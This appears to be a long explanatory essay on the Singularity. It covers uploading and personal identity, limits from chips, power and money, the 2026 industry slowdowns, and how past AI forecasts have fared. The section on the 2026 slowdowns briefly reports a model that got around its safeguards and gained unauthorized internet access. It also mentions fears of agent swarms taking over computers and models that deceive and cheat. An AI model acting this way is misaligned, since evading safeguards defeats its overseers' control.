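The philosopher Susan Schneider doubts that people would survive merging with AI. In *Artificial You* (2019), she criticizes the view that a person is a pattern of information, which would continue to exist if the same pattern ran on different hardware. Kurzweil holds a view of this kind. If a machine scanned your brain without harming it and started an exact copy on a computer, the copy would have your pattern, but you would still be lying in the scanner, and one person can't be two. Having your pattern is therefore not enough to be you. The copy would be no different if the scan destroyed your brain, so it is hard to see why your death would make it you.

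Merging raises a further problem, because it is supposed to change the pattern. A millionfold increase in intelligence might make someone a different person, even though a new memory doesn't. Schneider thinks that defenders of the pattern view have no principled way to say how much change a person can survive, and that people should be very cautious about radical enhancement while the question remains open.

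Scientific American (2010) described a Singularity Summit in New York where Chalmers discussed whether an uploaded person would still be the same person. He is more optimistic that they would be if the change is gradual. In his 2010 paper, he imagines surgeons replacing 1 per cent of a man's brain each month with circuits that do exactly the same job. After one month he is surely the same person, and no later month seems to make a bigger difference than the first. After 100 months the whole brain is artificial, but if he survived every step, he is still the same person. Chalmers considers this the safest way to upload.

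A skeptic can reply that many steps may be fatal together even if each one is harmless. Removing a single grain of sand never seems to turn a heap into something else, yet eventually there is no heap. Chalmers's example also keeps the brain's abilities the same throughout, while Kurzweil's merger would expand them enormously. Growing up provides some evidence for Kurzweil's side, since adults can do vastly more than they could as infants and most people think they are still the same individuals. But growing up takes many years and doesn't leave the original brain doing only a millionth of the work.

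Whether a person would survive merging with a computer matters a great deal to anyone considering it, and to Kurzweil's claim that the Singularity will happen to us and not just to our machines. It does not affect whether an intelligence explosion is possible, because an uploaded copy of an AI researcher could help design the next generation of AI even if the original researcher had not survived.

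## Could shortages, physical limits or human choice delay or prevent it?

An intelligence explosion would need chips, electricity and money, and people would have to allow it. A shortage usually slows such a process rather than stopping it, because high prices fund new factories. A physical limit could stop it at some level of capability. An obstacle would prevent an explosion altogether only if it kept AI permanently below the level at which one starts.

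Slow growth in the supply of computing power can delay an intelligence explosion for so long that the effect is almost the same as preventing it. If an explosion needs 100 times today's computing power, reaching that level takes about five years when computing power grows 2.5-fold a year, just over 11 years at 50 per cent a year, and about 33 years at 15 per cent. These delays matter most if better software alone can't drive an explosion.

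### Chips, electricity and money

The supply of AI chips is growing quickly. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* measures how much work all existing chips could do running AI agents. This capacity rose 4.6-fold in a year, faster than the chips' raw computing power, which rose 2.6-fold, because newer chips also have better memory and faster connections.

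The faster pace may not last. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian report on Li's estimate, notes that Nvidia's GB300 can do eight times as much of this work as the older H200. Nvidia's next platform brings a further gain of only about 2.2 times. Sevilla (2026) found in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that demand, measured in the tokens that models process, is growing faster than supply, so companies can run short of computing power even as supply grows rapidly.

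Some of the shortage comes from building times that software can't shorten. The table draws on Kahn's *The Bottleneck You Can't Code Your Way Out Of* and on *The Goal*, a note by Nieboer, an energy analyst at Enverus.

| What a data centre needs | Waiting time |
|---|---|
| Fuel cells or piston engines for power | often 18 to 24 months |
| Standard electrical equipment | about 2.5 years |
| High-voltage electrical equipment | 3 to 4 years |
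| Large gas plant with combined gas and steam turbines | up to 80 months |
| Heavy gas turbine ordered now | delivery in 2031 |

Chip factories are slow to build too. TSMC, which makes most advanced AI chips, planned to spend up to $56 billion on new capacity in 2026, and customers still wanted more, according to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*. The blogger Alderson doesn't expect new factories to make a large difference until 2028.

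Nieboer thinks chips are the tightest limit today, and that electricity and finished buildings will become the main limits as chip production expands. If power were already the main limit, he would expect to find unused chips in warehouses, and he hasn't. Owners would also be retiring old chips to free electricity for better ones, but customers are renewing contracts for old chips at higher prices. The chip analyst Dylan Patel agrees that chips are the tightest limit, according to *3 Bottlenecks to AI Compute*, and he doesn't expect power to be a problem in the United States.

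Memory is the scarcest part. In *Which AI Bottleneck Matters Most Right Now?*, upcurious reports that a gigawatt of Nvidia's Rubin systems requires about 170,000 wafers (the silicon discs that manufacturers cut into chips) for memory and 55,000 for processors. Memory makers lack the dust-free factory space to produce much more. Epoch AI finds that memory's share of the component cost of AI chips has risen from 52 to 63 per cent. According to La Opinión's *La inteligencia artificial se quedó sin fábrica*, Intel's chief executive expects the shortage to worsen in 2027, and forecasts of when it will end range from 2027 to 2030.

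Others, including Live Science's *Computing power is no longer the AI bottleneck*, consider energy the main limit. A teaching model from Stanford assumes that computing can grow only as fast as its slowest-growing input, which it takes to be energy capacity, at 15 per cent a year. But if AI had been limited to that rate, companies could hardly have used chips whose combined power was growing 2.5-fold. Companies can outbid other users of electricity and build their own generators, at least for a while.

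Power could still become the main limit soon. The Week's *Data centers* cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that only half of planned data-centre capacity may be built in the near term, because of shortages of workers and turbines, slow permits and local opposition. Energy efficiency isn't improving fast enough to offset the growth in computing. Heffernan's *The 2030 Compute Landscape* puts annual growth at fivefold for the computing used in the largest training runs and 1.34-fold for the energy efficiency of AI supercomputers. At those rates, the energy needed for the largest run rises about 3.7-fold a year, or nearly 200-fold in four years.

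Money may run short before chips or power do. Five American companies are on course to invest $700 billion to $800 billion in 2026, mostly in AI, according to La Opinión. If that doubled every year, it would reach about $12 trillion in 2030, roughly a tenth of the world's current annual output. Világgazdaság's *Fordulóponthoz érkezett a mesterséges intelligencia?* (2026) puts AI-related borrowing this year at over $500 billion. The extra interest that investors demand for the risk of lending to CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, rose by more than five percentage points in three months.

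Investment can't keep growing at this pace for many more years unless AI generates vastly more revenue than it does now. If that revenue doesn't come, growth in computing power will slow sharply, but existing chips will keep running and algorithms can keep improving. A financial crash would therefore be more likely to postpone an intelligence explosion than to rule it out.

### How far away are the physical limits?

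Landauer's principle puts the minimum energy for erasing one bit of information at kT ln 2. Here k is Boltzmann's constant, which relates temperature to energy, and T is the temperature in kelvins. At room temperature the minimum is

1.38 × 10^-23 × 300 × 0.693 = 2.9 × 10^-21 joules.

Nvidia's H100 chip uses about 700 watts to do nearly 10^15 operations a second, or about 7 × 10^-13 joules per operation. That is about 240 million times Landauer's minimum for erasing a single bit. This overstates the gap, because a single multiplication involves erasing many bits. If it erases 1,000, the H100 still uses about 240,000 times the minimum energy.

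Engineers will probably meet practical limits first. In 2023 Anson Ho, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu estimated that conventional chips could become about 200 times as energy-efficient as they were then. If efficiency improved by 34% a year, that would take 18 years. Further progress would need a different technology, such as reversible computing, which avoids erasing information and so isn't bound by Landauer's minimum.

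These limits rule out endless growth in computing from a fixed supply of energy, but they don't limit computing to near the human level. On Carlsmith's central estimate, one H100 chip does as much computing as the brain, though it uses 35 times the power. A one-gigawatt data centre could run about 700,000 H100s, allowing 1,400 watts each for the chip, its server and its cooling. With software as good as the brain's, they would be equivalent to roughly 700,000 researchers.

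The human brain also faces limits that don't apply to machines. It has to fit through the birth canal and run on the energy a body can get from food, and its signals travel at about a millionth the speed of signals in a wire. This supports Chalmers's view that evolution is unlikely to have come close to the highest possible intelligence.

A ceiling on intelligence limits how long an explosion can last. If the ceiling is 1,000 times the human level, intelligence can double at most ten times after reaching that of humans. If it is a million times the human level, intelligence can double at most twenty times. Either increase would transform human life. But the physical limits apply to computing, and as Thorstad argues, intelligence may grow much more slowly than the computing behind it.

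### The slowdowns of 2026

Chalmers thought that if an intelligence explosion didn't happen, the most likely reason would be that people or machines chose not to pursue it, and in 2026 two leading companies did slow down. In September, OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models, according to *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (Anews, 2026). One of the models had got around its safeguards and gained unauthorized access to the internet, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026).

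The same month, Anthropic's chief executive called on the whole industry to slow down. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gives two reasons. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. He also feared that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over computers across the internet. His plan has three steps:

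- Each leading company gives outside evaluators the same kind of access as its employees.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress, with help from their governments.
- Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, including China.

Anthropic committed to the first step, OpenAI followed, and both companies went further on 30 November. Anthropic had postponed the initial training of its next leading model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It had also adopted a 14-day wait before letting any new model that advances the frontier help improve the capabilities of later ones. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes a law to slow the self-improvement loop. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, the law would begin with a 60- to 90-day wait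 that a government agency could extend.

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Greg Brockman call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could rise as safeguards improve. They write that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than give up human control over the future. They suggest using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, together with other tests to decide when a model has reached a limit. OpenAI's chief scientist concedes that laboratories calculate perplexity in different ways, so their results are hard to compare.

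The delays have been modest so far. *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (UA.News, 2026) reports that Anthropic's smaller research projects continue and will make up for some of the lost time. A slower pace also saves money. Világgazdaság reports that only 27 per cent of Anthropic's spending on computing in the first half of 2026 went to serving paying customers. A six-week delay is therefore weak evidence that companies would accept a long and costly one.

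UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展* reports that Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, disagrees that the industry needs to slow down, and that President Trump was skeptical of Amodei's first essay. Nvidia sells the chips, so it would lose orders in a slowdown. Critics accuse Anthropic of seeking rules that would protect it from smaller competitors. An agreement between rivals to slow down might also count as an illegal cartel. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objects that Amodei writes at length about controlling AI without discussing how to control the officials who could shut it down. The same article, which is hostile to the plan, notes that Google released four leading models between mid-October and 18 November.

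In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi criticizes Amodei for asking too little. Amodei calls a complete pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might get ahead. Zvi thinks the American lead is large enough to weaken this objection, and wants Amodei to say whether he would support a pause that every country joined.

### Is it unstoppable if it is possible?

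Vinge would have predicted Google's releases. He wrote that "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will", because of competition for the advantages of automation. He also argued that a machine with rules strict enough to make it safe would be less capable than one without them, so competition would favour the dangerous machine. This argument applies directly to OpenAI's proposed limits. OpenAI agrees that caution is a disadvantage, and says its September pause came at a "real competitive cost", as NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports. But it does not conclude that rules are hopeless, and says the leading companies need common ones.

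Vinge assumes that if one developer stops, another can carry on unhindered. At present this would be difficult, because only three companies make the advanced memory that AI chips need, and the largest data centres use as much electricity as a city, which makes them hard to hide. Governments that controlled these supplies could slow a rival that refused to cooperate. They might not be able to do so for long, though, because better algorithms could make a ban much harder to enforce. If they cut the computing needed for a given model to a third each year, after five years it would need less than half of one per cent as much.

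Attempts to restrain dangerous technologies have sometimes worked and sometimes failed. In 1974 leading biologists called for a pause on certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. Researchers largely observed the pause until a 1975 conference at Asilomar in California replaced it with safety rules. By contrast, the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning biological weapons in 1972 and then secretly expanded its programme. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them now, despite the military advantage they offer.

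Nuclear treaties show that countries can sometimes restrain competition, but they offer more hope of delaying the Singularity than of preventing it. The treaties limited the spread of nuclear weapons after several countries had already built them. An intelligence explosion would only have to begin once, so an agreement could fail completely if one country broke it.

### Are a few years worth having?

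The economics writer Noah Smith argues on his blog, Noahpinion, that slowing AI down would achieve little. If AI can start an intelligence explosion once it is capable enough, it will reach that point sooner or later. Halving the pace of progress would move the date from 2032 to 2037, or from 2028 to 2030. Only a complete halt would prevent the explosion, and he doesn't believe people could arrange one. He also thinks AI safety researchers would be left behind as soon as it began.

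The arithmetic is right, but the length of the delay depends on how far off the explosion is. Halving the pace doubles the remaining time, so an explosion due in 2050 would move to about 2073. Smith's "few years" holds only if the explosion is already close.

Amodei thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels could greatly reduce the danger, because researchers can now study models that deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks. He considers the 2023 calls for a pause premature because the models of the time could do little of this, so studying them would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. His argument holds against Smith only if safety research makes enough progress before the explosion starts, which nobody can guarantee.

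Smith also treats a slowdown as stretching the whole process evenly, but a compulsory wait between models would have a different effect. Suppose successive rounds of self-improvement take eight weeks, then four, two, one and so on. The table shows how long the rounds would take under different rules.

| Rule | First ten rounds | Next ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| No slowdown | 16 weeks | 2.6 hours |
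| Half the pace | 32 weeks | 5.2 hours |
| 14-day wait after each round | 36 weeks | 20 weeks |
| 90-day wait after each round | 2.8 years | 2.5 years |

Halving the pace of an intelligence explosion would barely change the dangerous part, in which ten generations of AI pass in an afternoon. A wait of even two weeks before each new generation would stretch those hours into months. If each generation still brought a large improvement, AI would still reach very high levels, but people would have some time to examine each new model and decide whether to continue. This protection would last only as long as every developer capable of starting an explosion observed the wait.

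## What dates have been given, and how have they fared?

The value of slowing AI down depends partly on how soon an intelligence explosion would otherwise come. People have predicted dates for thinking machines since the 1950s. Some predictions are for AI that matches people and others are for a Singularity or superintelligence, and a forecaster can be right about one and wrong about the other.

### Dates for the Singularity

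Good wrote in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine was "more probable than not" within the twentieth century, and in 1970 he expected one in the early 1990s. No such machine had been built by either date.

Vinge worded his forecast more carefully. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years, and anyone can keep renewing a promise of "within thirty years". Vinge therefore gave specific years in his 1993 paper, writing that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He stood by 2030, barring a catastrophe, in IEEE Spectrum's special report of June 2008, and by the whole range in his notes for a 2010 talk, *The Technological Singularity*. The abstract of the 1993 paper does say "within thirty years", and that period ended in 2023. A critic who quotes the abstract can call the forecast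 a failure, but the range in the paper runs to 2030.

Kurzweil predicts the Singularity for 2045. *Superintelligence is coming soon*, a critical guide from AI Myths, quotes him as expecting that by then people will have multiplied their intelligence "a billion fold" by merging with AI. In his 2024 book, he keeps the date but predicts a millionfold increase. His forecast may have weakened even though the date hasn't changed, but he may not have been measuring the same thing both times.

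In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) made a case for superhuman AI within the first third of this century. This was a weaker claim than a bet on that date, and by 2008 he put the chance of superintelligence by 2033 at less than 50 per cent. IEEE Spectrum's chart of leading figures in the debate still labelled him a "true believer" who expected the Singularity within 30 years. Bostrom complained about the label, noting that the same chart correctly quoted his estimate.

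For the 2008 report, the magazine also asked ten technologists and scholars whether the Singularity would occur. Only three, the complex-systems modeler John Casti and the entrepreneurs Eric Hahn and Jim Fruchterman, expected it within 70 years, as a blog post on the report noted at the time. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter doubted that it would happen in the next couple of centuries. Jeff Hawkins, who founded Palm Computing, said runaway growth in machine intelligence would never happen. T. J. Rodgers, who ran a chip company, did not believe in technological singularities, and Pinker saw no reason to expect one.

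In his published comment, Gordon Moore called himself a skeptic and said he did not think the Singularity was likely, "at least for a long time". People often quote his answer as "never", which is stronger than what he said. Gordon Bell of Microsoft basically supported the idea but had trouble seeing the steps that would lead to it. The investor Esther Dyson was interested in a singularity that came from biology.

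A much earlier date comes from *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and several colleagues. The scenario has AI taking over AI research during 2027 and superintelligence arriving by the end of the year. Co-author Eli Lifland says in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that they wanted the story to be as plausible as such a detailed story can be. When they began writing, its timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median, the date he thought as likely to be too early as too late. By publication, his median for AGI had moved to 2028.

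| Forecaster | Year | Event | Date given | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Von Foerster and colleagues | 1960 | World population becomes infinite | 13 November 2026 | Failed |
| Good | 1965 | Ultraintelligent machine | Probably by 2000 | Failed |
| Vinge | 1993 | Greater-than-human intelligence | 2005 to 2030 | Open |
| Bostrom | 1998 | Superhuman AI | By about 2033 | Open |
| Kurzweil | 2005 | People merge with AI and multiply their intelligence | 2045 | Open |
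| Casti, Hahn and Fruchterman | 2008 | Singularity | By 2078 | Open |
| Hofstadter | 2008 | Singularity | Probably not for a couple of centuries | Open |
| Moore | 2008 | Singularity | Unlikely for a long time | No date to check |
| Hawkins | 2008 | Runaway growth in machine intelligence | Never | Open |
| Kokotajlo and colleagues | 2025 | Superintelligence, in a scenario | End of 2027 | Open |

Calling these forecasts "open" assumes that the Singularity has not already happened, which Altman and Musk dispute. Vinge's range ends in four years, so it can be judged by then. Hawkins's forecast that the Singularity will never happen can be disproved but never confirmed.

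### Dates for human-level AI

Predictions of human-level AI go back further, and the early ones were wrong. Markoff (2016) recalls a 1958 *New York Times* report on a "thinking machine" the US Navy wanted to develop from Frank Rosenblatt's work on neural networks. The newspaper expected it to be ready in about a year, for roughly $100,000. In the early 1960s John McCarthy, who named the field of artificial intelligence, thought human-level machines were a decade away. Herbert Simon, another founder of the field, predicted in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do.

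Kurzweil has predicted since 1999 that a machine will reach human-level intelligence by 2029. His test is a "valid" Turing test, in which judges who chat with a machine and with people can't tell which is which. AI Myths objects that a program might learn to deceive judges and be good at little else. In 2002 Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that a machine would pass by 2029. Their rules require three judges to each interview the machine and three people, spending two hours with each, so GPT-4.5's success in five-minute chats is not enough to win the bet.

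Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, in 2011 gave an even chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2028, and he repeated the date in 2023. Musk said in April 2024 that AI would probably be smarter than any one person by around the end of 2025. In January 2026 he moved the date to the end of 2026, or 2027 at the latest. Anthropic told the White House in March 2025 that it expected AI to match Nobel laureates across most disciplines in late 2026 or early 2027.

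IEEE Spectrum's *Human-Level AI Is Right Around the Corner—or Hundreds of Years Away* (2017) collected predictions of when computers would be as capable as the brain, a different question from the one in the 2008 survey. Marcus expected machines to need another 20 to 50 years to read and reason about new situations as fluently as people. The economist Robin Hanson expected brain-level computers to take about a century if engineers managed to copy brains, and two to four centuries if they didn't. The roboticist Rodney Brooks instead considered machines as intelligent and as conscious as people, which he said were well over 100 years away. In 2008 he had only "strongly" suspected that such AI would not arrive before 2030.

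| Forecaster | Year | Event | Date given | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Navy, as reported | 1958 | Thinking machine | About 1959 | Failed |
| McCarthy | Early 1960s | Human-level AI | Early 1970s | Failed |
| Simon | 1965 | Machines that can do any human work | 1985 | Failed |
| Kurzweil | 1999 | Human-level AI that passes a valid Turing test | 2029 | Open |
| Legg | 2011 | Human-level machine intelligence | Even chance by 2028 | Open |
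| Marcus | 2017 | Machines that read and reason as fluently as people | 2037 to 2067 | Open |
| Brooks | 2017 | Machines as intelligent and conscious as people | After 2117 | Open |
| Musk | 2024 | AI smarter than any one person | End of 2025 | Failed; he moved the date |
| Anthropic | 2025 | AI that matches Nobel laureates in most fields | Late 2026 or early 2027 | Falling due |

Merging the two tables would misrepresent several people's views. Hawkins denied that there would be a Singularity, but in the same answer he was optimistic about AGI, saying that people would build machines more intelligent than humans and that this "might happen quickly". Moore was doubtful because he thought machines would not match human hands and bodies, even if they became "intellectually more capable than humans". Good's loop requires only intellectual ability, so Moore's reason does not rule out an intelligence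 explosion.

Forecasters also differ on the gap between human-level AI and the Singularity. Kurzweil puts it at sixteen years, while in *AI 2027* the step from automated programming to superintelligence takes less than one year. If a machine won Kurzweil's bet in 2029, his date for AGI would have held up well, but his date for the Singularity would still be untested.

### How accurate have forecasters been?

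Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala published the best-known study of AI forecasts in 2012. They collected 257 predictions about AI, of which 95 gave a date for human-level machines. More than a third of those dates fell 15 to 25 years after the forecast. Experts' dates looked much like those of non-experts and those that had already failed. *Future Studies can have great relevance to economics* gives the median date as 2040. Armstrong and Sotala found no support for the popular theory that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save their own lives.

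This is good evidence that expertise had not helped forecasters up to 2012, and a reason to distrust anyone who predicts AI in about twenty years without giving an argument. It doesn't prove that forecasts whose dates haven't yet passed are wrong. The collection is also limited to people who chose to publish a date, and people who think AI is very far off, or who have no idea when it will arrive, have less reason to publish one.

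Kurzweil has made enough short-range predictions for people to grade, and *The Trajectory to the "Technological Singularity"* counts 147 of them. In 2010 he graded 147 of his own predictions and found 115 entirely correct, 12 essentially correct, 17 partially correct and 3 wrong. By his own grading, 86 per cent were entirely or essentially correct.

Independent graders were much harsher. In 2013 Armstrong asked volunteers to judge 172 predictions Kurzweil made in 1999 about 2009. They rated about 43 per cent true or weakly true and about as many false or weakly false, including his prediction that people would create most text by dictating to a computer. In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise with Kurzweil's predictions for 2019, and the volunteers rated more than half of them false rather than weakly false.

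A score of 43 per cent on specific claims ten years ahead is respectable, and Armstrong thought so too. But Kurzweil's accuracy fell as the horizon lengthened from ten years to twenty, and his date for the Singularity was forty years away when he published it. *The Trajectory to the "Technological Singularity"* observes that most of his predictions are about side effects of progress, not steps towards the Singularity. A correct forecast about portable computers is therefore little evidence about whether machines will redesign themselves.

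Hardware forecasts have done better than forecasts of intelligence. Moravec projected in 1988 that computers with roughly the brain's processing power would be available by 2010. IEEE Spectrum's 2008 report includes an estimate that supercomputers would pass 10 quadrillion operations a second within a decade, and Japan's K computer did so in 2011. That speed is ten times Carlsmith's central estimate of what the brain needs. Yet no machine in 2011 could hold a sensible conversation, so treating the hardware date as the date for AGI would have been badly wrong.

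### What forecasters expect now

The research group AI Impacts has run the largest surveys of AI researchers. It asked some respondents when "high-level machine intelligence" would exist, meaning that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It asked others about the full automation of labour, meaning that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. Both questions concern when this will be feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it. The table gives the years by which each milestone has a 50 per cent chance of being reached, according to the combined forecasts.

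| Survey | Researchers | Every task | Years away | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 45 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 38 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 | 2116 |

An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that could do every task could also do every occupation. AI researchers' forecasts for the two should be about the same, but a 2023 survey gave 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations, a gap of 69 years. The researchers evidently don't have a firm date in mind, and headlines could use either year.

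AI Impacts asked separately about an explosion, describing an argument that once AI does nearly all research and development, a feedback loop could make technological progress more than ten times faster in less than five years. In 2022 the median researcher thought there was an "about even chance" that this argument was broadly correct. Asked to assume that high-level machine intelligence existed, the median researcher put the chance of machines "vastly better than humans at all professions" at 10 per cent within two years and 60 per cent within thirty. A report that "researchers expect the Singularity by 2060" would therefore combine the date from one question with the event from another. If high-level machine intelligence arrived in 2060, these answers would imply a 10 per cent chance of vastly better machines by 2062 and a 60 per cent chance by 2090.

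The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, runs a standing panel of experts on AI. In a survey published in November 2025, it asked the experts what share of the panel would choose each of three descriptions of AI progress at the end of 2030. In the "rapid" description, AI compresses years of research into days or weeks and outperforms any human software engineer. On average, the experts expected 23 per cent of the panel to choose "rapid" progress and 28 per cent to choose "slow" progress. They made these forecasts before the speed-up that METR measured at Anthropic became public.

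The forecasting site Metaculus asks when someone will announce the first general AI system. To qualify, a single program must pass a two-hour Turing test, assemble a model car from its instructions, answer exam questions in dozens of subjects and solve programming problems. The community's median date was about 50 years away in 2020, but by December 2024 it was 2031. Because the test includes assembling the car, a system could transform AI research and still not qualify if it lacked a good robot hand.

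The AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo leads, forecasts a milestone closer to the self-improvement loop, the "automated coder". This is AI good enough that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median forecast moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and that Lifland's moved by a similar amount. Its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), from August, moved the dates slightly earlier again. People might still have to choose the experiments after this milestone, so reaching it would not in itself mean AGI or an intelligence explosion. The original model also relied on METR's time horizon, which is measured on tidy benchmark tasks.

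METR's November report on Anthropic came after both updates. Responses to it have been less precise about timing than a median forecast. Cotra's one-year extrapolation to superintelligence was conditional, and Amodei's "near future" for AI that builds its own successor is very vague.

### Is it always postponed?

The charge that AGI is always twenty years away fits part of the older record. McCarthy's ten-year forecast and Simon's twenty-year forecast both proved wrong, and many of the forecasts that Armstrong and Sotala collected predicted a wait of roughly twenty years. Recent dates have slipped too, Musk's by at least a year and *AI 2027*'s by a year before publication. In late 2025, Kokotajlo postponed his estimate for AGI to about 2030, but he has since moved his estimate for the automated coder earlier.

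In the AI Impacts surveys, however, the predicted time remaining fell from 45 years to 24 between 2016 and 2023, or three years for each year that passed. If the date had kept receding, the time remaining would have stayed about the same. Two-thirds of the fall came between the last two surveys, when ChatGPT appeared, so it may partly reflect excitement. Kurzweil and Legg have not postponed their dates in decades, or nearly that long. Both dates are now only two or three years away, though they may still turn out to be wrong.

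Skeptical forecasts have often failed as well. In 1997 the astrophysicist Piet Hut told *The New York Times* that it might be a hundred years before a computer beat people at Go, but it took nineteen. In 2021 professional forecasters predicted that by the following June the best AI would solve 12.7 per cent of a set of competition mathematics problems, but it solved 50.3 per cent. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, people with excellent records on other questions gave AI a 2.3 per cent chance of gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and specialists gave it 8.6 per cent. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reached that standard in July 2025.

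Hofstadter, a skeptic who in 2008 doubted that the Singularity would come for a couple of centuries, said in a 2023 interview that his beliefs were collapsing and that AI might soon leave humanity far behind. In IEEE Spectrum's 2008 report, Brooks, another skeptic, listed four abilities that any true AGI would need: the object recognition of a 2-year-old, the language of a 4-year-old, the manual dexterity of a 6-year-old and the social understanding of an 8-year-old. He thought achieving them might take 10 years or 100. AI has since far surpassed a small child in language and arguably in recognizing objects, but no robot has the manual dexterity of a 6-year-old.

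The optimists' failed predictions are mostly about general intelligence, while the skeptics' are about particular tasks such as Go or olympiad problems. Both groups may have made the mistake of assuming that a hard task requires general intelligence. People who assume this will expect the task to take machines longer than it does, and once a machine succeeds, they will expect general intelligence too soon. Hofstadter speculated in 1979 that a program able to beat anyone at chess would be generally intelligent and might get bored with the game. Deep Blue, which could only play chess, beat the world champion in 1997.
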